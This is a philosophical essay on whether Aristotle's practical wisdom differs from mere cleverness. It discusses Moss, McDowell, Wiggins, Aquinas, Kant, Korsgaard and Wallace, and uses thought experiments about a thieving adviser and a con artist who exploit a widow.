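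A more general worry is that pleasure may accompany a good person's judgement without producing it. Aristotle says at 1113a29–32 that the good person judges each thing correctly and that different things are pleasant to different characters. Hämäläinen takes him to mean only that the better someone's character is, the more reliably his feelings indicate what is good. Bermúdez accepts that this may be all Aristotle means there, but replies that Aristotle elsewhere makes character the cause of how ends appear. The Eudemian argument is one example, since its conclusion is about what causes the goal to be correct.

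### How far this is Hume's view

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers facts, including what causes what, so we can use it to learn how to get something we want or that the thing we want does not exist. But a desire does not represent the world, so it cannot be true or false. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" and concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

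Readers who call Aristotle a Humean have in mind only the division of labour between desire and reason. Hume would say that the thieving adviser reasons badly only if he is wrong about some matter of fact, such as whether the widow's daughter reads the statements. Aristotle thinks the adviser's end is itself mistaken. He also holds that we want our ends because we find them good, a view Moss herself describes as un-Humean.

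Aristotle and Hume also differ about what training does. Hume knew that custom and education shape what people want. But if basic desires are neither correct nor incorrect, a good upbringing can make them kinder or more convenient for other people but not more accurate. For Aristotle, the apprentice's year of reading out statements has helped her see more accurately what is good, because she now finds honest dealing attractive and it really is good.

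### Wisdom as cleverness plus good ends

The simplest version of the Humean reading neatly explains the distinction in Book VI by treating wisdom as cleverness plus good ends. The loyal adviser and the thieving one have the same skill and differ only in what they want. This fits Aristotle's remark that wisdom and cleverness are close in reasoning but differ in decision.

This view also has an odd consequence. If someone replaced the thief's desires with the loyal adviser's while he slept, the thief would wake up practically wise without having learned anything.

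The chief objection to this view is that it makes wisdom an intellectual virtue in name only, since the wise person's thinking would be no better than the swindler's. In a 2014 essay, *Was Aristotle a Humean?*, Moss admits that her opponents can explain much more substantively how wisdom differs from cleverness and why it is superior, since they can say that wisdom gives a person the right end.

Part of her reply is that reason has far more to do than the word "means" suggests. Sapkota reports that she takes the "things towards the end" to include what would be just or generous in the circumstances, as well as the steps for bringing it about. Suppose the widow's roof is leaking and she asks the loyal adviser to waive his fee. He wants to be generous, but that doesn't tell him what to do. Waiving the fee might help her, or it might leave her feeling that she can no longer call him with questions.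 He might do better to charge her as usual and spend an hour finding out whether her insurance covers the roof. Russell (2023) makes the general point that ideals are too indefinite to act on, and that practical intelligence has to work out what acting generously would look like in concrete circumstances.

This shows that wisdom involves intellectual work, which a well-meaning person could do badly, but not that the work differs from what a clever person does. The thief also starts with a vague aim, to take as much as he safely can, and he has to work out what "safely" means with this widow, this daughter and this bank. He may even need a fair idea of what generosity looks like, because he has to pass for a generous man.

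It is also unclear how vague the ends that character supplies are. Bermúdez argues that they can't be very vague if Aristotle compares them with the starting points of geometry, which have to be definite enough for theorems to follow from them. Aristotle's own examples of ends include health and wealth, which have some content. Bermúdez quotes Moss as saying that reason "merely makes explicit what is already contained in the appearance". This helps Moss answer people who say that reason settles the end by making it definite. But it also gives wisdom a smaller role, which makes the objection about cleverness harder to answer. If she gives reason a larger role in making ends definite, she comes closer to saying that reason decides what we aim at.

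Her account contains a better reply, based on the step where intellect turns an appearance into an opinion. The two advisers differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. One believes truly that dealing honestly with the widow is good, and the other believes falsely that the best thing is for her money to become his. Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a *true* state involving reason, so this difference belongs to the intellect even if character caused it. If one of two equally careful surveyors starts from an incorrectly recorded benchmark, all his heights will be wrong, although he has made no error in surveying. We can call his colleague's map better without calling his colleague a better surveyor.

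So the simplest formula is not quite Moss's view, and the charge that wisdom is intellectual in name only is too strong. But the charge is partly right, because although Moss holds that wisdom is a true state of the intellect, on her view the intellect isn't responsible for the part of wisdom that cleverness lacks. The good surveyor was lucky in his benchmark, and likewise nothing the wise person's intellect has done explains why it began from a true opinion. If the apprentice had trained under a crook, she might have assented just as readily to the opposite appearance. Gao, in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, argues that a virtuous person reasons about her ends as well as her means, which would rule out simply taking her ends from her upbringing.

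### Authority and responsibility

Aristotle says practical wisdom gives commands (1143a8–9), and he expects the desiring part of the soul to obey the reasoning part. Bermúdez thinks readings like Moss's cannot explain this, because if reason only finds the means to ends that character has already set, it seems to assist character rather than rule it.

In her 2014 essay, Moss compares desire to a person who wants things of a certain kind, doesn't know which things are of that kind, and so defers to a wise friend. Patients obey doctors in much the same way, although the wish to be well is their own. This gives reason genuine authority when a person doesn't know what would satisfy a desire, but it is less clear that it does so when appetite has a definite object and reason forbids it. Müller, in *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, agrees with Moss that virtue of character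 belongs to the non-rational part of the soul, but defines it by that part's relation to correct reason and calls it a love of practical wisdom. On that view, a good person's desires are already inclined to follow reason, so reason can direct them without having produced them.

Hämäläinen considers moral responsibility the most serious problem for Moss. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily, yet we do not hold them responsible as we do adults. Hämäläinen infers that adults must also have the power to choose by reason, independently of how things appear to their non-rational part. If habit alone determined which ends appeal to us, we would not have this power.

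Moss may not have to worry about this. On her view adults still deliberate and make decisions, which animals cannot do. Aristotle also addresses the problem in Book III, chapter 5, where he imagines someone protesting that everyone pursues what appears good to him and that nobody controls the appearance. He replies that if a person is somehow responsible for his own state of character, he is also somehow responsible for how the end appears to him. Moss can adopt this reply. It may not be good enough, since other people begin forming our characters before we can do anything about it, but that is an objection to Aristotle rather than to her reading of him.

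Sapkota raises the case of incontinent people, who keep the right end without being good. If Moss says that their grasp of the end is incomplete, she has to explain what would complete it. Sapkota says practical wisdom would, while Moss might answer that better habituation would, because the incontinent person's appetites still need training. Both answers are compatible with what Aristotle says about incontinence, so the case does not show which is right.

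### The end that habit cannot supply

The hardest case for Moss comes from Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle argues that the happiest life is one of contemplation, the activity of understanding the highest truths. In her 2012 book Moss calls this an "important complication". Practice in just and brave actions gives no experience of contemplation, so it can't make a contemplative life appear good. Moss allows that intellect may provide the content of this end, but says it does so by abstracting from an appearance that character has already provided. A well-brought-up person already finds excellent activity attractive, and then discovers that contemplation is the most excellent activity.

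However, people do not come to enjoy contemplation in the way they come to enjoy acting justly. A child can share her sweets because her father tells her to, and later find that she likes sharing. But a learner cannot come to enjoy understanding by first going through the motions. If she copies out a proof without following it, she gets none of the pleasure of the proof. She needs teaching, and Aristotle says at the start of Book II that virtues of thought come mostly from teaching. In Book X he also argues for preferring contemplation, partly because it is the most continuous and self-sufficient activity. Somebody persuaded by his arguments has learned something about the best life that her upbringing had not taught her, and she may come to see her practical life as partly a matter of making room for contemplation.

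Moss can still say that desire has to come from character, since only a person with the right upbringing is likely to listen to such arguments or act on them, but she can't easily maintain that the content of our ends comes entirely from character. The exception doesn't directly help her usual opponents, however, because contemplation belongs to theoretical wisdom (*sophia*), which Aristotle distinguishes from practical wisdom. Someone who thinks that practical wisdom itself grasps the end still has to show that it does so in everyday justice or generosity, where people have been shaped by years of habit.

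## The view that practical wisdom itself grasps the end

On the intellectualist reading, practical wisdom itself grasps or shapes the end, in everyday justice and generosity as well as in contemplation. Its supporters often start from a sentence in Book VI, chapter 9 (1142b31–33), where Aristotle says that good deliberation is correctness about what conduces to the end, "whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, takes him to mean that the wise person judges the end truly, and concludes that discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. But "whereof", like the Greek it translates, could also refer to what conduces to the end, in which case Aristotle credits wisdom only with true judgements about means. Because the sentence is ambiguous, intellectualists also argue from what deliberating, perceiving and acting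 involve.

### What the widow's security consists in

Aristotle says that we deliberate about the things "towards" an end. Wiggins points out that this phrase covers two relations. A drug is towards the relief of pain because it produces that relief, and the end is definite before we look for the drug. But something can also be towards an end by being part of what the end consists in, as singing the first verse is part of singing a song. If deliberation includes asking what an end consists in, Aristotle can deny that we deliberate about ends and still hold that reason helps settle what we pursue.

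Suppose the loyal adviser, who wants the widow to be secure for the rest of her life, has two plans. Under one, she sells her house, moves to a flat and buys an annuity, which pays a fixed income until she dies. Under the other, she stays in the house and lives on her savings, with perhaps one chance in ten of having to sell in her late eighties. If security means never running out of money, he can show by arithmetic that the annuity is better. But she has told him that the thought of leaving the house keeps her awake, and he has noticed that she would rather go without than ask her daughter for anything. He concludes that her security consists largely in staying where she is and owing nobody, and that a small risk of moving at eighty-eight damages it less than a certain move at seventy-nine. He could not have reached this conclusion from facts about interest rates, and he needs it before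 he can look for means in the ordinary sense, such as a fund for repairs.

The adviser began by wishing for the widow's security and now wishes for her to stay in her house. Terence Irwin, quoted in Cammack's *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (2013), describes practical intelligence as forming "wishes for particular ends" in this way. The adviser isn't free to specify the end however he likes. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation on Aristotle and Kant, points out that a person's other ends, which may conflict, are relevant to how best to specify any one of them. If the widow could no longer manage the stairs, the adviser's concern for her health would give him a reason to reconsider whether she should stay.

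The thief also has to make a vague aim definite when he works out how much he can safely take. Wiggins can reply that the two men answer to different standards. On his reading of Aristotle, we wish for something because we think it good, rather than the other way round. The thief can decide how much risk is acceptable by considering how much he is willing to bear, but the adviser may be entirely satisfied with his idea of the widow's security and still be wrong about it. Aristotle also defines cleverness as the ability to reach a target that someone has already set, so it doesn't include judging whether the target is worth setting.

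Cammack thinks this reading of "towards the end" destroys Aristotle's distinction. If asking what counts as the end is deliberating about things towards it, the phrase "deliberating about the end" has no meaning left, and Aristotle had no reason to keep denying that we do it. She adds that he describes his own inquiries into happiness with verbs for considering, examining, searching and defining, and never with the verb for deliberating. She argues that we can't deliberate about our ends because they come from nature, and so are no more up to us than how a word is spelled or how the Scythians are governed.

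This is a good objection to the claim that we deliberate about ends, but Cammack allows that specifying an end may be another sort of rational activity. The objection also leaves the judgement within the adviser's deliberation. What would make the widow secure isn't up to him, but which plan to recommend is, and he can't choose between the plans without judging what her security consists in. Cammack's own proposal doesn't fit neatly with either side. She associates ends with *nous*, which she places in the theoretical part of the intellect, so ends would be rational but not the work of practical wisdom.

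The philosopher Agnes Callard also holds that the end stays fixed during deliberation, but she thinks deliberating depends on ethical character. She compares it to geometry. A student constructing a square inside a circle has to follow the rules of construction rather than just draw four lines that look right. Someone deliberating about wealth likewise aims to get it in a way that keeps it good for her. On this view, the thief gets his money much as a careless student gets her square, and he has not deliberated as well as the loyal adviser, even if neither deliberated about an end.

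Wiggins's account also makes conflicts between virtues hard to resolve. Suppose the widow asks whether her late husband managed their money well, and he didn't. Honesty and kindness seem to require different answers. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that if the virtues are parts of happiness and serve nothing higher, we have no common end by which to decide between them. Wiggins leaves the decision to what he calls situational appreciation. Crifasi would avoid the difficulty by denying that we deliberate about ends, but he too says situational appreciation is vital to putting any virtue into practice. So both need some account of what it is to appreciate a situation.

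### Seeing which fact matters

The best-known account is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell says he is less concerned with what Aristotle thought than with the philosophical issues, so his argument supports an Aristotelian position more directly than a reading of Aristotle.

McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, and calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". A tendency to spare people's feelings would not be enough for kindness, because sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though another person will be upset. A kind person has to be able to tell when this is so.

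A Humean will want to divide this sensitivity into noticing facts and caring about them. McDowell considers someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends, together with her awareness that this friend needs comforting, seems to explain what she did. But the same two states could explain the conduct of someone who went to the friend while thinking that she ought to be elsewhere. They also don't explain why this concern came into play and not another, since she may also have promised the host that she would come. What needs explaining is why the friend's trouble stood out as the fact to act on, or in McDowell's term, why it was salient. His argument that we can't divide this state into awareness and desire runs roughly as follows:

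1. To see a fact as salient is to see it as a reason for acting that silences the competing reasons, so that they don't count at all here and now.
2. If this state consisted of neutral awareness plus a desire, the desire would have to explain why this fact stood out and not another.
3. Concern for friends can't explain that, because she has other concerns that might have come into play.
4. Only her whole conception of how to live could explain it.
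5. Nobody can set out that conception as a list of principles or a ranking of concerns, so we can understand it only by understanding how she sees particular situations.
6. Therefore her conception of how to live is not a separate ingredient that we could add to neutral awareness.

McDowell supports premise 5 by saying that however subtle a set of rules is, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to their author. If he is right, a clever person with bad ends lacks more than a good premise. If we gave the thieving adviser the rule "put your clients first", he might sincerely follow it by telephoning a grieving client at breakfast about her pension.

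McDowell also rejects what he calls the "blueprint" picture of deliberation, in which a person first forms a correct vision of the good life and then looks for the best way to realise it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he objects that a good life is a way of living, not a final state, so living well isn't like constructing a building from a plan.

McDowell can accept that habit matters. As Schuringa (2022) explains in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, McDowell thinks that upbringing shapes desire and reason together until practical wisdom becomes second nature. Through the same practice, learners come to want to do good things and become able to say why those things are good. On this account, Moss's apprentice, who grew to like going through statements with her clients, would have been learning at the same time to recognise a client who nods without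 understanding.

Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, defends the Humean division. He replies to premise 5 that nobody can write down rules for what she finds delicious or attractive either, because her desires are too many and too complex. He also uses desire to explain silencing, arguing that someone who knows she won't act to get a thing doesn't weigh it. The reply about rules is fair, since our inability to codify something doesn't show that it isn't a desire. McDowell can answer that people make mistakes about what kindness requires, whereas it is hard to be wrong about whether one likes strawberries. Sinhababu agrees that morality is objective in a way that deliciousness isn't, but he doesn't think it follows that we detect the two by different kinds of mental state.

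### Acting from knowledge of the fine

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* approaches the question by looking at how people carry out decisions, which is where it locates cleverness. In its example, a sister has decided to offer her proud brother money. This suggests a quick answer to the puzzle of why practical wisdom is useful, namely that advice leaves too much open for a well-meaning person to rely on someone else's wisdom.

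The paper argues that this answer is incomplete. A surgeon also needs knowledge to carry out the decision to remove an appendix, so the example doesn't show how wisdom differs from a craft. And if someone followed the sister's advice and said everything right by luck, we would still need to know why that isn't acting well.

The paper's own answer depends on a comparison of four patients who want to take a pill that will cure them. The first wants it for some unrelated reason, the second only because she is afraid of her doctor, and the third because she trusts her doctor, who has said it will make her better. The fourth is herself a doctor and wants it because she knows why it cures the disease. All four will recover if they take the pill, and recovery is all that medicine aims at. But only the fourth patient's action expresses knowledge of why the pill is the thing to take. In the paper's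 terms, health guides her action, while the trusting patient merely acts according to health.

Patients can borrow a doctor's knowledge because health is the same however they come by it. But the sister acts well because her grasp of what makes the offer fine (*kalon*, Greek for noble or admirable) guides her choice of words. Someone who recites the same words on instruction, like the mimic of Spanish, lacks that grasp, so practical wisdom can't be borrowed as a doctor's knowledge can.

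On this account, the sister's grasp of her end continues to guide her after she has made her decision, shaping how she raises the subject and when she stops pressing. The paper concludes that setting good aims is the joint task of character and wisdom, but it doesn't side with the usual opponents of the Humean reading. It argues that both sides assume that reason can directly affect only mental states such as beliefs and desires, which then lead to action. According to the paper, Aristotle holds that a clockmaker's skilled repair of a watch is itself an exercise of reason, as much as mathematical reasoning is.

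The thieving adviser, however, is also guided by his aim when he picks the hour of his visit. The paper accepts this, because it takes cleverness to be the ability to act guided by whatever aim one has assumed. Its claim that the fine cannot guide the thief relies on Aristotle's view that the true end appears only to good people. The paper therefore explains what grasping the end would add to someone's conduct better than it shows that bad people can't grasp it.

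If these arguments succeed, wisdom differs from the rogue's skill in more than its goal. Suppose the thief wakes up with the loyal adviser's desires. On the simplest Humean view, he is now wise. On Wiggins's view, he wants the widow to be secure but has hardly begun to think about what that means for her, and he may well sell her house. McDowell would doubt that the thief could acquire the adviser's desires alone, because giving him all the adviser's concerns, so that the right one came into play on each occasion, would also give him the adviser's way of seeing things.

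### The con artist who sees what a friend sees

All this is easiest to believe of a thief who sees a tired old woman only as an easy target. A gifted con artist is more perceptive. Suppose one befriends the widow and, after eight months, invites her to invest in a company that doesn't exist. During those months he notices that she still puts out two cups, that she hates pity but likes people to ask her opinion, and that Sunday is her worst day. A friend of thirty years has noticed the same things. Both call on Sundays and ask what she thinks of the news, and both leave her feeling better.

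The con artist is more like a fluent Spanish speaker telling lies than like the mimic, who would be lost if anyone asked her a question. He has a good answer even in situations he has never met before. He could also say what the widow's security consists in, and if someone paid him to draw up a plan for her, it might be better than the loyal adviser's.

Sinhababu's account easily explains the con artist. Just as hunger draws a person's attention to ripe strawberries, kindness draws a person's attention to a pedestrian with a broken leg. It also makes her impatient if her phone is slow to start when she needs to call an ambulance, and she is more affected if she can hear the man moaning than if she only sees him through a window. A callous person might ignore him or think about robbing him. Sinhababu concludes that kindness works as other desires do. Greed draws the con artist's attention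 to the same facts that the friend notices out of kindness, so the two have the same information but want different things. Sinhababu also thinks his account is simpler than McDowell's, which uses desire to explain hunger but adds a special perceptual capacity to explain kindness.

McDowell can distinguish noticing a need from treating it as a reason. He grants for the sake of argument that awareness of a friend's trouble doesn't move anyone to act without some further concern. The con artist is as aware of the widow's loneliness as her friend is, but the friend treats it as a reason to call her. The con artist's reason for calling is her money, and he uses her loneliness only to choose the day. If she lost all her money on a Saturday, he would know that she'd be lonelier than ever the next day, but he wouldn't call.

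The Humean will ask what the con artist fails to know. The con artist can say that her loneliness is a reason for a friend to ring, and he can predict what the friend will do about it. Saying that he doesn't see it as a reason may only be another way of saying that he doesn't care. In a note, McDowell allows that someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it is close enough to his own. This helps explain how con artists succeed, but it is awkward for McDowell, because if the con artist understands the friend's way of seeing and merely doesn't share it, what he lacks looks very much like a desire.

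Intellectualists have a better argument if they start from what practical wisdom is about. Aristotle's wise person judges truly about living well as a whole, including his own life. The con artist is accurate about the widow's needs, but he thinks that her savings are worth more to him than her friendship, and that her loneliness gives him no reason to do anything. If there is a truth about what is best for a human being, as Aristotle believes, then these judgements are false, however well he understands her. The con artist may have something like *sunesis*, or comprehension, which Aristotle distinguishes from practical wisdom in chapter 10 because it judges practical matters well but does not command.

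Moss could accept nearly all of this, and would attribute the con artist's false beliefs to years of enjoyable swindling. The con artist is therefore a problem for anyone who says that bad people can't notice what good people notice, but his example doesn't show whether his false judgements about what is worth having come from a failure of intellect or from his habits.

### What would decide between the readings

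Many intellectualists accept that virtue makes the goal right, because they take "virtue" to mean full virtue, which involves reason. This reading fits the end of Book VI well. It fits the Book VII passage on starting points less well, because Aristotle there includes *natural* virtue, which lacks understanding. That passage supports Moss's reading, as does the Eudemian argument.

The best text for this view is Book VI, chapter 11 (1143a35–b5), which McDowell cites on the importance of appreciating particular cases. Aristotle says there that particulars are the starting points from which we reach the end, that we must have perception of them, and that this perception is *nous* (intellect). If he means that people learn what is worth pursuing by using the intellect to see particular cases correctly, then the intellect does more than assent to an appearance that character has supplied. To answer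 this, Moss would have to show that the perception belongs to the non-rational part of the soul even though Aristotle calls it *nous*. A convincing account of these lines would do more to settle the dispute than another reading of 1144a7–9, which both sides can already explain.

Aside from how to read Aristotle, the question is whether two people could agree in every judgement, including judgements about who has reason to do what, and still want different things. Suppose the con artist comes to love the widow and returns her money. If he lacked only the right desire, he should now be as good a friend to her as her old friend is. An intellectualist would expect him to make mistakes in situations that swindling gave him no practice in, such as when kindness requires telling her something that will make her like him less. A Humean could attribute some of these mistakes to lingering greed. The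 mistakes would support the intellectualist only if the con artist's affection were steady and he still couldn't tell what a friend would do.

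## Whether a clever wrongdoer reasons badly

Even if the con artist is wrong to value the widow's savings above her friendship, he could still be reasoning well, because people can reason well from false beliefs. A detective who trusts a forged letter may reason correctly from it and arrest the wrong man. So it is still unclear whether having bad ends is a fault in someone's practical reason or leaves that reason intact. The answer depends partly on what bad people are like, and Aristotle describes them in two very different ways.

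### Aristotle's two portraits of the bad person

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts the incontinent person with the self-indulgent one, whom the translation in *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue* calls "profligate". The incontinent person regrets giving in to pleasure, while the self-indulgent person thinks he is right to pursue it, stands by his decision and feels no remorse. Aristotle compares incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes, and vice to chronic diseases such as dropsy. He calls the self-indulgent person incurable and says that bad people, unlike incontinent people, do not know what is wrong with them (1150b29–36).

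Aristotle compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the bad person to a city that follows its laws but has bad ones (1152a20–24). The bad person could be an excellent planner. He pursues excessive pleasures even when he has little appetite for them (1148a17–22), so he need not have cravings that interfere with his planning.

Aristotle describes bad people differently in Book IX, chapter 4, where he asks whether a bad person can be a friend to himself. Their souls are divided, and they have an appetite for one thing but wish for another. They look for company because when they are alone they remember the dreadful things they have done and expect to do more. Some come to hate life and kill themselves. Bad people, he says, are full of regret (1166b7–25).

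If the thieving adviser is like the bad man of Book VII, he has no inner conflict about what he does, so anyone who thinks he reasons badly must find the fault in the end he pursues. If he is like the bad man of Book IX, he also fails by one of his own standards.

Some scholars think the two accounts conflict. Julia Annas suggests that Aristotle wrote the chapter in Book IX earlier. Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, agrees that they conflict but thinks we should forgive Aristotle, because both accounts are true to how we experience wicked people. A man who does terrible things calmly seems barely human to us, and we want him to suffer, as the man in Book IX does. This may explain why readers find both accounts convincing, but it concerns our reactions to the wicked man and doesn't tell us whether he is at peace.

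Thomas Brickhouse reconciles the passages by treating them as stages in a life. A man begins by methodically making money to pay for his pleasures. His appetites grow until they drive out his reasoning, as Aristotle says strong appetites can (1119b7–10), and he then regrets no longer sticking to his plans. On this view, a clever villain is likely to lose the use of his cleverness as he gets older. But Roochnik points out that the self-hatred in Book IX seems too strong for someone who only regrets his lack of discipline. Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, adds that a young man ruled by his appetites could equally learn to pursue pleasure more calmly, which would reverse Brickhouse's order.

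According to Solis, Sarah Broadie gives priority to Book VII. She takes the wishes in Book IX to be idle, like wishing never to die, so they make the bad person unhappy without affecting what he does. Solis objects that Aristotle describes the wish as pulling against the appetite, which an idle wish would not do.

Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, gives priority to Book IX instead. He thinks Aristotle's bad person never has a settled view of what is good. Such a person thinks it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor, as Aristotle says of many people in Book I. Müller's case depends partly on where the word "always" belongs in a sentence at 1146b22–23. He translates the sentence as describing someone who always thinks, when a pleasure is at hand, that he should pursue it. That person may only have a habit of approving whatever attracts him, whereas someone who thinks that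 he should always pursue the pleasure at hand has a principle. Müller explains the bad person's regret as disappointment that his pleasures turned out painfully for him, and thinks he would otherwise regret nothing.

Müller says that such a person can be as clever as anybody and could even run a Ponzi scheme, but would keep it going only as long as he found it pleasant. On Müller's view, the villain with firm principles, who suppresses his pity to carry out his plan, is a perverted kind of self-controlled person. Müller thinks this villain is in one way better off than the ordinary bad person, because he guides his life by a reasoned conception of the good.

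Solis replies that a city that stands by its bad laws does not change them from day to day. He thinks Aristotle is describing two kinds of bad people. In Book IX, chapter 3, Aristotle asks whether to give up a friend who has turned bad, and says that we should try to reform him unless he is incurable (1165b13–20). So some bad people must be curable, and Solis argues that these are the ones who regret what they have done.

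He illustrates this with two invented characters. Igor grew up indulging himself, never came across anything better, and has no wish that conflicts with his pursuit of pleasure. Connor grew up the same way, but on a long holiday he lived among people who disapproved of overindulgence, and he came to value moderation. At home he went back to his old habits. His wish for moderation is now too weak to change what he does, but it makes him disgusted with himself.

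This seems to be the best reconciliation, because it relies on a distinction Aristotle himself draws one chapter earlier. Its weakness is that in chapter 4 Aristotle says bad people are full of regret and makes no exception for incurable ones.

A thief like Connor reasons badly by his own standards, because he keeps acting on a view of the good that he partly rejects. A thief of Müller's kind may patiently steal the widow's money and then lose it betting on horses, because by then he cares about something else. Igor has neither problem. If people like Igor exist, a wrongdoer can skilfully pursue consistent aims, and we can criticise only the aims themselves. None of these readings implies that a bad person is worse at judging when the widow will sign.

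### Aquinas on the good robber and the crafty friend

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who adopted much of Aristotle's ethics, asks in his *Summa Theologiae* whether sinners can have prudence (II-II, question 47, article 13, in CCEL's online English text). By prudence he means practical wisdom, since *prudentia* is the Latin for *phronesis*. He answers that there are three kinds of prudence.

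For Aquinas, someone has false prudence if he arranges things well for a bad end that seems good to him, as when people call a man "a good robber". A good businessman or sailor has true but incomplete prudence, because he finds suitable means to a good end, but the end belongs only to his trade. So does a person who deliberates and judges well about life as a whole but fails to command himself to act. Complete prudence means deliberating, judging and commanding well for the good end of a whole human life, and no sinner has it.

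A person can therefore be prudent in one respect but not in another. When the thieving adviser moves a client's money out of a failing company, he shows the businessman's incomplete prudence, which good and bad people can both have. His plan to rob the widow shows the robber's false prudence.

So far the fault lies in the end, as in Aristotle's unscrupulousness. Aquinas adds a fault in the means. New Advent's *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance* begins with "prudence of the flesh", the vice of people who organise their lives around bodily goods, and then turns to craftiness (*astutia*), which uses false or counterfeit means and which Aquinas considers a sin even when the end is good. In CCEL's translation, guile and fraud both carry out craftiness, though Aquinas associates fraud more with deeds than with words.

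For example, the loyal adviser wants to move the widow's money into safer holdings, but she is fond of her late husband's shares. He falsely tells her that a new law requires her to sell them. She sells, and she is better off. His goal is noble and he achieves it, so by Aristotle's definition his cleverness deserves praise. Aquinas would call it craftiness. Aristotle wouldn't approve of the lie either, since he says in Book IV that falsehood is in itself bad and blameworthy, but he has no separate name for skill that is corrupt only in its means.

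Aquinas counts a well-meant lie as a failure of reason, and he defends this by comparing action with science. A scientist can go wrong by reaching a false conclusion, which is like having a bad end, or by reaching a true conclusion from false premises, which is like reaching a good end by counterfeit means. Aristotle had similarly said that deliberation isn't good if it arrives at the right action through a false step.

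The comparison isn't exact, because the scientist believes her false premise, whereas the adviser knows that the law doesn't exist. The widow is the one reasoning from a false premise. To find an error in the adviser's own thinking, Aquinas has to say that the adviser wrongly judges deception to be a suitable way of treating her. Like a judgement about ends, this is a judgement about what is worth doing, so someone who doubts that reason can detect bad ends will also doubt that it can detect bad means.

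### Kant's physician and poisoner

Immanuel Kant separates skill from goodness more sharply than Aristotle or Aquinas. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:415; English text from Lumen Learning), he compares the instructions a physician follows to cure a patient with those a poisoner follows to be sure of killing someone. As instructions they are "of equal value", because each achieves its purpose perfectly. Kant calls them imperatives of skill, and says they don't address whether the end is rational or good. He adds that parents have their children taught many skills because they can't know what ends the children will later have, but usually neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

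Imperatives of skill are hypothetical, meaning they apply to someone only if she has a certain end. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* gives the example of a person who is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that the only way is to stop eating chocolate. She can't consistently keep the aim and refuse the means. Because she still wants the chocolate, she experiences giving it up as something she *ought* to do, but this "ought" disappears if she abandons the diet.

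Kant uses "prudence" in a different sense from Aquinas, to mean skill in promoting one's own happiness. Everyone wants to be happy, so nobody can escape the demands of prudence by giving up that aim. These demands can also show that some other aim is not worth having. In a footnote, Kant says that a man who is good at using other people for his purposes, but can't combine those purposes to his own lasting advantage, is clever and cunning but on the whole imprudent. A swindler who ends up friendless and in prison would be an example.

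Moral requirements are categorical, so they apply to people regardless of what those people want. Kant thinks these requirements also come from reason. The poisoner can follow the imperatives of skill perfectly, and if he inherits a fortune and nobody suspects him, perhaps those of prudence as well. He still acts against reason, because he violates a moral requirement.

Aristotle could not accept the middle part of this. On his view, practical wisdom covers both living well oneself and treating others justly, and the successful poisoner has brought a great evil on himself. Some criminals seem to do very well, so it is an advantage for Kant that he doesn't need to claim that crime always harms the criminal. But his answer depends entirely on showing that morality is a requirement of reason, and the comparison of the physician and the poisoner isn't meant to show that.

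### Whether instrumental reasoning can stand alone

Many philosophers accept Kant's imperatives of skill and go no further. They think that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends and has nothing to say about the ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, argues that this position is unstable. Using the passages that *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes from her, we can set out the argument like this:

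1. Suppose that the only principle of practical reason tells us to take the means to our ends.
2. The mere fact that someone is going to pursue an end does not show that he has a reason to take the means, because a fact about what he will do doesn't establish what he ought to do.
3. So the principle must say that if he has a reason to pursue the end, he has a reason to take the means.
4. His reasons for his ends cannot all come from further ends.
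5. Therefore some other principle must give people reasons to pursue certain ends, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

If she is right, it is a mistake to praise the thief's choice of means as perfectly rational while denying that reason applies to his end. Either he has a reason to want the widow's money, in which case there are standards for ends, or he has no such reason, in which case reason does not require him to bring the papers late.

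The argument doesn't establish what the standards for ends are, so it leaves open whether they permit theft. To reach morality, Korsgaard relies on her account of autonomy. As Wallace (2001) explains it, she thinks that choosing an action involves accepting a general law about what counts as a reason for it, and that this also commits a person to the moral law. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that this confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality, which Kant kept separate.

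The best reply to the argument itself is Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001). Wallace borrows the word "cleverness" from translations of Aristotle but uses it more narrowly, for skill in pursuing ends that a person believes are bad. His example is a drinker who decides at midnight, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum, and ingeniously finds the only shop in town that will sell him one. If he stayed on the sofa while still fully intending to get the rum, he would be irrational in a further way. So the demand to take the means to an end seems to apply even when someone sees no good reason for the end.

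Wallace explains how this is possible by following John Broome, who treats the demand as a rule about combinations of attitudes. If a man believes that it is raining and that rain means the match is off, he can't consistently deny that the match is off. But it doesn't follow that he ought to believe the match is off. He may have no good grounds for thinking that it is raining, in which case he should give up that belief instead. In the same way, the thief can't consistently intend to take the widow's money, believe that he must bring the papers late to get it, and not intend to bring them late. He can meet the demand by deciding to bring them late or by deciding not to rob her.

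This lets us say that the thief reasons well about means without saying that he has any reason to rob the widow, which avoids the problem in step 2. Korsgaard is still right that such a rule gives incomplete guidance, because it doesn't specify which of his attitudes the thief should give up. But an incomplete rule can stand alone. For example, people can obey or break the laws of logic even though those laws don't specify which premises to believe.

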